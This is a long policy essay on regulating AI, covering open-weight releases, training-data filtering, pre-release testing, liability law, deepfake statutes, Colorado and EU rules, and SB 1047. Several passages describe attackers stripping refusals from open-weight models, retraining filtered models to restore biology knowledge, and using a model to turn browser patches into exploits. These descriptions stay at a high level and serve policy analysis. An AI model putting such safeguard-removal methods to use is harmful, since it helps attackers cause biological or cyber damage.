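A developer could instead try to avoid teaching the model dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering text about dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. Then they tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker would.

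The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter removed. Earlier methods, which add protection after the main training, had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is probably the best evidence that an open-weight model can have a meaningful safeguard, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a well-funded group could keep training for longer than the researchers did.

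Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave papers about particular viruses out of the training data and still have a useful model. But finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, so a model without that skill would be bad at programming, which is one of the main things people buy models for.

Mowshowitz thinks frontier models with open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, because users can easily remove any restriction. This argument is fair for refusals but less convincing for filtered training data, where the user has to train the model on what was left out. That difference may not matter much if the worry is hacking.

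### The last chance to require anything

Ng's premise about control fits open weights well, but only once the developer has published them. Before then, the developer can test the model, filter the training data, give defenders early access, or decide to sell the model as a service instead of releasing the weights.

A legislature that wants any of these steps has to require them before release. Once the weights are public, no firm controls a malicious user's access to the model, and the developer could not carry out an order to intervene.

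Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a useful test might measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran such a test before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

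*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai also voluntarily held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai then published them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Two weeks isn't long, and Z.ai alone decided what result would have been bad enough to stop the release.

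This reply to Ng shows when a duty has to apply, but not that any particular model is too dangerous to publish. That depends on how much the model adds to what people can already do. The reply also leaves an unpleasant trade-off because, as Mowshowitz puts it, no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and let people publish any model they like, whatever the government knows about it.

### Developers in other countries

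The most serious objection to pre-release duties is that the best open-weight models come from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common scale built from benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

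If a US law had forbidden Amazon to release Ergo on 1 December, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model by this measure whose weights had been public since 4 November. The law would have deprived American users of an American model without delaying attackers, unless Ergo was better than Kimi at something attackers wanted.

A government could go further and ban its own companies from using Chinese models. US officials reportedly considered this in July 2026. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei replied that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people who want to carry out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

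Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* (July 2026) argued that Chinese companies would probably stop releasing their best weights fairly soon, because open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would endanger China too. It cited a Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions.

GLM-5.3 was the first real test of the prediction that China will act in its own interest. The model can build complete working attacks by itself, according to Fasano and colleagues, and Z.ai published it anyway. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months later. Beijing could still change course, but anyone who makes that prediction now has to explain why China hasn't acted.

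Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that this would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons because such weapons threaten China too. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Both measures could slow foreign developers that American safety law can't bind, and would help Anthropic commercially.

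A national frontier AI bill can't stop open-weight models from spreading. It can still apply to developers in its jurisdiction, which would matter a great deal if an American company were about to publish the weights of a model well ahead of its Chinese rivals. As of December 2026, no American company had published such a model.

### The July 2026 letter

The talk of restrictions led much of the technology industry to defend open weights publicly. On 24 July 2026, Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed.

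The letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with an economic case. Start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Customers can keep their data private and aren't tied to a single supplier, and competition lowers prices.

It then argues that openness is good for safety. Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and outside researchers can examine open weights for weaknesses. Closed models can be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories admit that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions".

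That request is close to the applications argument, since lawmakers would wait for demonstrated harm before responding. Waiting is riskier given the admission about modified copies, because a government can't recall the model after it has caused harm.

Amodei agreed with much of the economic case, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears it would help attackers more in biology, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even in the best case, as it did with the Covid vaccines.

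Mowshowitz, much more rudely, called the letter "cheap talk" and suspected that many signatories just wanted free models to lower the price of something they buy or increase sales of something they make. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models. But commercial motives don't make an argument wrong, and Anthropic also has commercial motives for disagreeing.

His better point is that a model's weights can't be checked the way open-source software can. Programmers can read source code line by line, find a mistake and send everyone a correction, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights that way. Mozilla, which strongly supports open AI, found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. So researchers can test these models and examine their internals, but they often can't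 see what data the models were trained on.

Open weights help safety research, as Ng argued in TIME, and AISI says some of its own work requires access to them. Mowshowitz mentions an alternative: letting selected researchers study a model's internals without putting the weights online. That would serve a well-connected laboratory better than an unknown graduate student.

Some of the benefits people cite come from models that no frontier AI bill would cover. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that fits on the phone. SB 1047's threshold would have excluded that model. The hard cases are the few open-weight models near the frontier, and for these one can support both open weights and testing. OpenAI signed the letter the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he was open to mandatory testing before deployment,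 though he added that the "right version matters a lot".

### What three or seven months is worth

If capable open-weight models are coming anyway, the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Estimates of this gap vary, partly because they measure different things:

| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
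| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

Not all of these figures measure how long defenders have. Raschka's 93 days runs from the release of the first public closed model at Kimi's level of ability to 3 December. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights a month earlier, so defenders had 64 days between that closed model and the first open one at the same level. Developers of closed models may have reached that level privately before the public release, which would give defenders longer if the developers shared access with them.

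Consider a flaw in software that many websites use. The PHP flaw that Calif found in August got its patch on 21 October, so going from discovery to patch took between seven and twelve weeks. Suppose it takes 60 days from the arrival of a capable closed model to find and patch such a flaw. Suppose also that half of the websites still exposed install the patch every 30 days. If an open model arrives after T days, the share of websites still exposed is:

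(1/2)^((T − 60)/30)

| Gap before an open model arrives | Days left to install the patch | Websites still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 4 | 91% |
| 93 days | 33 | 47% |
| 210 days (seven months) | 150 | 3% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern should hold more widely. Finding and fixing the flaw takes the first two months, when almost nobody is protected, so nearly all the benefit comes later. A seven-month gap therefore gives far more than twice the protection of a three-month gap, and a law or voluntary delay that added a few weeks could matter more than it sounds.

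The calculation assumes that defenders get the capable model on the first day. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing Mythos Preview only to a trusted group. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models arrived about five months later. That is an impressive number, but the vulnerabilities still had to be fixed. Saxe complains that restricting Mythos kept it from other defenders while open models were spreading. Companies outside the programme may have had almost no head start.

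It also assumes that all website owners eventually install patches. If a tenth never do, the share still exposed after seven months is about 13 percent instead of 3 percent, and even a longer delay would not bring it below 10 percent. It further assumes that attackers have no other source of help, which is doubtful for a government with its own models or a criminal with a reliable jailbreak.

Once a capable open model exists, attackers can use it to turn security patches into attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The user only had to click a link. A head start helps defenders fix old flaws, but it can't help with flaws that are patched after it ends. For those,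 software makers will have to deliver updates much faster.

In biology, a few months may help very little. If Amodei is right that defence takes years, a seven-month gap would end long before a vaccine was ready. It might still be long enough for quicker measures, such as getting companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders more carefully.

### Preparing for models that anyone can get

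In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want much more work on reducing risk by means other than aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central.

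Resilience has a big advantage over every kind of AI law because it doesn't depend on controlling which model attackers use or knowing who they are. A server patched against a flaw is safe from attacks on that flaw whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one, stolen weights or no AI at all. A hospital with good backups can recover from an extortion attack even if no one finds out who was responsible. Governments can start building resilience without an agreement with China.

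Defence also takes money and effort from millions of organisations, many of which have neglected basic security for years. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, for instance. A small town's water company is unlikely to do much better because models have improved. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change slowly, and that applies to defence as much as to the rest of the economy.

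Laws on use can't reach an attacker abroad who runs a private copy of a model. People sometimes use the case for resilience to argue against frontier AI bills, saying there is no point in regulating models that will spread anyway, but the same reasoning would count against the argument for regulating applications instead. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this mistake and favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment.

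Testing before release can also support resilience directly. Defenders need to know which attacks are about to become easy, and the developer of a new closed model is often the first to find out. In late July, Mowshowitz guessed that abilities like those of Mythos would probably reach open models within a year. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues had written that open models with such abilities already existed. A water company would have had no reason to start preparing without a warning, and would have had trouble preparing in that time even with one.

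## What can laws on harmful use prevent?

In August 2024 the *Los Angeles Times* ran opposing columns about SB 1047 by Lekas and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. They disagreed over whether the law should regulate only harmful uses. Last thought that approach was misguided because cyberattacks and biological weapons are already illegal, and he wrote that the bill would add what was missing, "a way to prevent harm before it occurs". Perault also starts from the fact that such uses are already illegal, but concludes that governments should enforce the laws they have and pass few new ones.

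Paul Lekas, who handles policy for a software industry association, preferred laws against foreseeable harms such as biased predictive policing. He compared SB 1047 to halting production of a medicine because someone had overdosed on it. Last also cited medicines as products that companies have to test before selling. The two comparisons are quite compatible, since governments require trials of medicines before sale and leave them on the market despite overdoses.

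Last's objection is strongest against criminal law. In the United States, making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon already carries a sentence of up to life in prison. Attempting it carries the same sentence, so the police can arrest a plotter before anyone falls ill. A new law against doing the same thing with AI could hardly add to the penalty.

But the argument for regulating applications covers more than crimes. A law on use can also require checks before harm occurs, such as the official review of medical devices. Whether such checks are needed depends on how well the threat of having to pay damages afterwards would prevent harm.

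### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Shavell gave four conditions for choosing between liability and prior duties. They give different answers for different uses of AI, even within one hospital.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for tumours on scans. The hospital knows which patients it sees and whether its doctors check the results, but an official writing rules for every hospital does not. That favours liability over rules, because liability lets the hospital choose the precautions that suit it. The official might know more about rare faults, though, having seen reports from hundreds of hospitals.

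The hospital or its insurer can probably pay for a missed tumour, and the patient has a fair chance of discovering the mistake and suing. Suppose the same hospital also uses software to screen job applicants. An applicant it wrongly rejects will usually get only a polite email and may never learn that software was involved, so the hospital has much less reason to fear a lawsuit.

Liability usually costs less to administer than duties imposed in advance, especially when accidents are rare. Courts and lawyers cost money only when something has gone wrong, whereas a duty imposed in advance costs every company money every year, including companies that would never have hurt anyone.

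Shavell concluded that liability suits the ordinary accidents that courts handle, and that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

### A company that could do more damage than it can pay for

Suppose a company uses AI agents to operate electricity networks. It has $5 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agents will cause a disaster costing $100 billion. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance.

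The precaution is a good deal for society:

$100 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) = $50 million a year in expected harm avoided

The company can't lose more than it has, so its own calculation is different:

$5 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) = $2.5 million a year in expected losses avoided

A company interested only in money would skip the precaution, because it would spend $20 million to save $2.5 million. Society, however, would gain $30 million a year from the precaution after subtracting its cost.

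Shavell (1986) analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. He also imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility might spend too little on safety, and it might build a plant that should not be built at all.

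The $2.5 million figure assumes strict liability, where the company pays for a disaster however careful it was. Under negligence the incentive is sharper, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing even if the disaster happens. In the example, taking the precaution would remove the company's whole expected loss of $5 million a year instead of half of it. That is still far less than $20 million, but it would make a difference for a richer company:

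| Company's assets | Yearly gain under strict liability | Yearly gain under negligence | Would it pay $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million | No |
| $30 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |

The negligence column holds only if a court would recognise the precaution as part of reasonable care. A court might not do so for a new technology, and the company could then skip the precaution and still escape liability.

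Insurance doesn't fix this by itself. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, but only $5 million of that would protect the company's own money. The rest would protect its victims, so the company has no financial reason to buy full cover. If a law required full cover, and the insurer could check whether the precaution was in place, the company could cut its premium by $50 million by spending $20 million on the precaution.

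In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argued that developers of frontier models should face a similar requirement. They would be strictly liable and have to carry more insurance for more hazardous systems. He accepted that the worst harms might exceed any policy an insurer would sell, so he suggested large punitive damages, beyond compensation for the victims, in cases that come close to disaster.

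His idea would also work for the electricity company, at least in principle. Suppose smaller accidents with the same cause happen 100 times as often as the disaster, or about once every ten years. A court could add $950 million to the damages for each one. The company could afford that, and over time the payments would add up to the $95 billion of harm that it could never pay for all at once. But if a disaster comes without any smaller accidents first, the courts have no earlier case in which to add those damages.

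A regulator could more simply order the company to take the precaution, but it would need to know that the precaution exists and roughly what it costs. If the precaution cost $60 million a year instead of $20 million, the same order would waste $10 million a year. Compulsory insurance leaves more of that judgement to the insurer, though it is still a duty that applies before any harm occurs.

None of this shows that the duty should fall on a model's developer, because a law on the use of AI in power networks could require the electricity company, as the deployer, to take the precaution or buy insurance.

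### People whom penalties don't deter

The electricity company doesn't want a disaster. An attacker does, so the law has to work differently on him.

A penalty deters someone who thinks he may be caught and who minds the punishment. A terrorist who expects to die in his attack doesn't mind the punishment. A hacker working for a foreign government probably doesn't think he'll be caught, since his employer won't hand him over. A fraudster who thinks his chance of conviction is 1 in 500 may not care much whether the sentence is five years or ten.

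Suing such people is even less useful, because someone who releases a virus could never pay for the deaths it causes. Duties to register a project or submit it for review beforehand suit a hospital, but he won't comply with them.

Criminal law still allows the police to investigate and the courts to imprison offenders who are caught. It also deters people who are only half committed, and some of the helpers a serious plot may need. Last's claim that it leaves something missing is right for the few people it doesn't stop, and a few people might be enough for a bioweapons attack.

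Companies that those people depend on are much easier to deter, because they have addresses, money and reputations. They include model developers, but also companies that sell laboratory supplies, synthetic DNA or computing power.

### Sexual deepfakes and fake reviews

The argument for regulating applications applies most naturally to sexual deepfakes, because the harm comes from a recognisable act by a particular person. Lekas listed Indiana, Minnesota, Texas, Washington and California among the states that had passed laws on intimate deepfakes or AI in election advertising by 2024.

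The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The penalty is up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act threatens offenders with prosecution and requires platforms to remove the pictures. A teenager who fakes a nude picture of a classmate often has no money, so the threat of damages may mean little to him. The threat of prosecution may stop him, since his victim can often guess who did it. If it doesn't, the platform can limit how far the picture spreads, and platforms have money to lose. But the removal duty starts only after someone has published the picture and the victim has found it.

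The Act places no burden on most model developers, but it requires platforms to run a complaints system. Civil liberties groups worried that people would use false complaints to get lawful pictures and posts removed.

The European Union went further after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The scandal led to a new ban, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and treats users and makers differently, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can break it in two ways:

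- by selling a system intended for making them
- by selling a system that foreseeably and repeatably makes them without significant technical changes, if it lacks adequate safeguards against this

The second rule can cover a general chatbot that nobody designed for the purpose. Europe named the ban after a harmful use, but the ban now requires companies that build image systems to add safeguards. Lawmakers evidently didn't think punishing users was enough, even for a harm well suited to laws on use.

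Fake reviews are easier to deal with. The Federal Trade Commission's rule of August 2024 lets it seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from businesses that knowingly write, buy or sell them. Ng was right that a model can't verify whether the person asking for a review is a real customer, but a shop that commissions 300 fake reviews knows that no customers wrote them. The shop can also be identified and usually has some money, so the threat of a penalty should deter it. Honest shops have to do almost nothing to comply. The rule is harder to enforce against anonymous review sellers abroad.

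In September 2024 the Commission also acted against a toolmaker, accusing Rytr, a small AI writing service, of offering a feature that could write detailed false reviews from very little information. Rytr agreed to stop offering it. In December 2025, under new leadership, the Commission cancelled its order against Rytr, deciding that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Ng's side can reasonably cite this as a case where the law ended up targeting the person who posts a fake review rather than the tool.

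### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical software for decades. A company that wants to sell a program for spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays generally has to submit evidence to the agency first. The most common route is to show that the program is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. Riskier devices need much stronger evidence, often from clinical trials.

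This is a prior duty on an application, and it works for the reason Ng gave the senators. The program has one job, so everyone can agree on what a good result looks like. The company can test it on a few thousand X-rays that specialists have already read, then count how many collapsed lungs it misses and how many healthy patients it flags. A patient couldn't run this test, and a hospital could do so only with a lot of work.

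In the 2025 financial year, the FDA charged about $24,000 for a review by the common route and about $540,000 for the most demanding one, not including the cost of gathering the evidence. Critics have long complained that comparing a new device with an older one can let weak products through.

The system also has a gap for general-purpose models, because the FDA's authority over a product depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot that millions of people ask about chest pain may not count as a medical device if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis. Any law based on intended purpose will have trouble with products whose users decide what to use them for.

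### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law that applied across industries to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Those that used them would also have had to assess the systems' effects every year.

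Colorado's AI law never took effect. The state delayed it from February to June 2026, and it drew a lawsuit and a lot of criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

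ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. The remaining provisions mostly require disclosure and give people a chance to have decisions reconsidered. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the main duties. Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it tends to fail. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what part the system played, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

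If a landlord's screening software rejects a tenant because it wrongly matched her with someone who was evicted twice, the new law lets her find this out, correct the record and ask a person to review the decision. This helps her more than a polite rejection email would. It also directly addresses one of Shavell's conditions, since people can't complain about a decision they don't know software influenced.

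Now suppose the data about her is accurate, but the software gives unfairly low scores to people from her neighbourhood. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that people can't correct scores or predictions under the new law. She can still ask a human to reconsider, or sue under existing discrimination law. But she would see only her own case, which makes an unfair pattern hard to spot. The yearly assessments that Colorado dropped might have revealed the pattern.

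The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, if it can be fixed. A company can therefore often wait for a warning before it complies, which saves money for careless companies as well as honest ones that make mistakes.

Nobody seems to know what compliance will cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no cost figures, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The state promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. At the same time, the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

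The law covers non-profits and has no exemption for small organisations. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only to businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. This exempts many small companies, so their applicants and tenants don't get the new rights. The California rules also exclude systems whose output a qualified person reviews before making the decision.

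### Europe's high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has the world's most ambitious rules on how AI is used. It labels some uses high-risk, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell systems for these uses will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the system. Some organizations that use these systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

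These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices. The same law largely exempted AI in machinery, which will follow separate machinery rules. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

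The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires accuracy and human oversight, but a company that makes hiring software needs to know how accurate the software has to be and what a supervisor must be able to do. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards are supposed to turn legal requirements into concrete procedures. Without them, companies couldn't have been sure whether they were obeying the law.

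These duties have prevented nothing so far because they haven't taken effect. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply in the meantime. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the price of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total increase of 5 to 9 percent. That estimate deserves little confidence because the Commission made it before anyone had written the standards.

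Ng assumed that governments can judge uses because people know what results they want. Delays in Europe and Colorado suggest that knowing this isn't enough. Almost everyone agrees that hiring software shouldn't discriminate, but neither government turned that goal into working duties on schedule. The EU's duties on general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since August 2025. Rules on use can work, as they do at the FDA, but the FDA has had decades of practice with products that each do one thing.

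### Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks people underestimate how burdensome rules on use can be. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) does not object to enforcing existing laws against fraud and other crimes, and expects this to remain the main way of dealing with criminal uses of AI. He objects that many laws that claim to regulate use make companies do paperwork before any harmful use occurs, citing Colorado's original law and the fundamental rights assessments in the EU AI Act.

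Such duties fall on every company that uses AI for a listed purpose, which could eventually be most of the economy, so even a modest cost per company adds up quickly. In a made-up example, if 10,000 companies each spent $50,000 a year on assessments, the total would be $500 million a year. The assessments would be worth it only if they prevented at least that much harm each year beyond what the fear of lawsuits already prevents.

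Ball also argues that the paperwork leaves unanswered the hard question of what responsible use looks like in a particular industry. He would rather have regulators set objective, measurable standards. The delay in Europe supports him on this, because lawmakers wrote the duties before anyone had worked out how to meet them.

This argument is easy to take too far, since medical device review also imposes a duty before use, and few people want to abolish it. Ball accepts that some uses deserve an assessment in advance. His faith in lawsuits also looks optimistic for decisions that people can't see, like the rejected job application, and some paperwork exists because the victims would otherwise never find out.

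Ball's other criticism is that laws that only punish use leave the police and the taxpayer to deal with harm, much of which the developer could prevent more cheaply. He thinks this is unjust. Suppose AI agents could commit 10,000 successful frauds a day, or 3.65 million a year. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, covering every kind of online crime. The police would have to respond to each fraud, while the developer whose model made them possible might have no duty to do anything.

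This is a strong argument as long as the developer can detect the fraud, and a developer is more likely to detect 10,000 similar messages from one account than a single fake review. The argument doesn't work when a fraudster runs their own copy of an open-weight model.

Ball favours a voluntary alternative to bills like SB 1047, in which private organisations authorised by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. So someone can think laws on use are inadequate and still dislike most frontier AI bills.

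### Which harms suit laws on use

A law on use works well when the harm has a culprit whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Prior duties on particular uses can help where lawsuits are weak, provided the use has a clear purpose that someone can test. Real cases vary a great deal:

| Harm | Can the victim find out who is responsible? | Could that party pay? | Would a penalty deter it? |
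|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's software misses a tumour | Usually | Yes, with insurance | Yes |
| Screening software wrongly rejects a tenant | Rarely, unless the law requires notice | Usually | Yes |
| A teenager publishes a sexual deepfake of a classmate | Often | Rarely | Often |
| A company's agents black out a region | Yes | Not in full | Not enough |
| A gang abroad defrauds thousands of people | Rarely | Rarely | Hardly |
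| A terrorist releases an engineered virus | Perhaps | No | Probably not |

Liability and existing regulators can handle the hospital case, and Colorado's new notices should help the tenant. Dealing with the deepfake requires criminal law and fast removal, and probably safeguards in the software as well. Regulating applications makes sense in these three cases, even if the laws need more work than Ng suggested.

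Preventing the blackout requires a duty that applies before any harm occurs, but this could still be a rule on use. US electricity companies already have to meet cybersecurity standards, and a regulator could add rules for AI agents to them.

The gang and the terrorist are different because the law can't do much to the person who causes the harm. It has to work through companies that could stop him or limit the damage. Some of these companies become involved only after the model has been used. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and a law could require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Ng could support both measures without abandoning his argument. But if the model supplies the part of the attack that is otherwise hardest to get, a law that leaves out its developer misses one of the few chances to stop the attack before it happens.

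## What would rules on models cost developers, and whom would they cover?

In June 2024, Ng argued that the term "hazardous capability" in SB 1047 put developers at risk of being held responsible for other people's misuse. He made the argument in the letter that compared models to motors, which ran in The Batch's *The AI PC Arrives* (2024).

Legislators rewrote much of the bill later that month and again in August, so his claim needs checking against more than one text.

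### What the first version required

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a hazardous capability as one that would make it much easier to cause a listed harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model or removed its safeguards.

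Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have such a capability or come close to having one. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it could train the model only under a full safety plan, and before release it needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing critical harm with the model or anything derived from it.

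Even this version of the bill did not make a developer automatically liable for every disaster. The attorney general could sue only over a violation of the bill, which required safeguards to be reasonable rather than perfect.

Developers still had good reason to worry. Any altered copy of a model counted as a derivative, no matter how much training someone else had added to it. A court could impose a civil penalty for a violation that had harmed no one. A developer also had to make its sworn statement about a model before the model existed.

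The California Chamber of Commerce called that last requirement a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer can't test a model before training it. The Chamber also said the bill would prevent the training of frontier models altogether, which was an overstatement, since a developer could skip the certificate and follow the safety plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) accepted the basic point about testing, and the committee removed the certificate in June. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model then had to follow the full plan.

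### What the amendments changed

Most of the other concessions came in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main changes to a developer's liability were these:

| | February 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Certify under penalty of perjury that the model won't be hazardous, or follow a safety plan | Follow a safety plan |
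| Standard for the plan | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Reasonable care |
| Copies that other people fine-tune | The original developer's responsibility without limit | The original developer's responsibility up to a limit |
| Main civil penalty | For any violation | Only for a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Most a first violation could cost in penalties | 10 percent of development costs, leaving out labour | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute |

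Suppose a criminal finds a new jailbreak and uses a model to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. The law in Ng's motor comparison would make the developer liable whatever precautions it had taken. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer would have a strong defence if it had tested for this kind of attack, followed its safety plan and taken precautions as good as its competitors', because the text listed all of these as relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A developer that had promised to test for hacking but skipped the test to release its model sooner would probably lose.

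Ng still used the comparison after these changes, in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 29 August 2024). He acknowledged that some amendments had made the bill "less bad", naming the end of the perjury penalty and the new dollar thresholds.

The final text was still strict in some ways. It barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability on to customers. It also let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had happened, although Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

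Ng's worry about hindsight also still applied after the amendments. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a jury finding a developer's precautions unreasonable a few years after they had seemed sensible, when opinion about AI had shifted. Reasonable care is already the usual standard in negligence law, but courts can judge a surgeon against decades of surgical practice, and they have much less to draw on for frontier models. The state's guidance wasn't due until January 2027, a year after the penalties were to begin.

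Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that if a developer's safest legal course is to do whatever its competitors do, nobody will risk trying a new approach to safety. His message was attached to the *Open Letter* in which LeCun and more than 200 others asked for a veto. The bill's final text did tell courts to compare a developer's plan with its competitors' plans, but it also let them consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, which gives some credit to a company that does better than the rest.

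### Open models that other people alter

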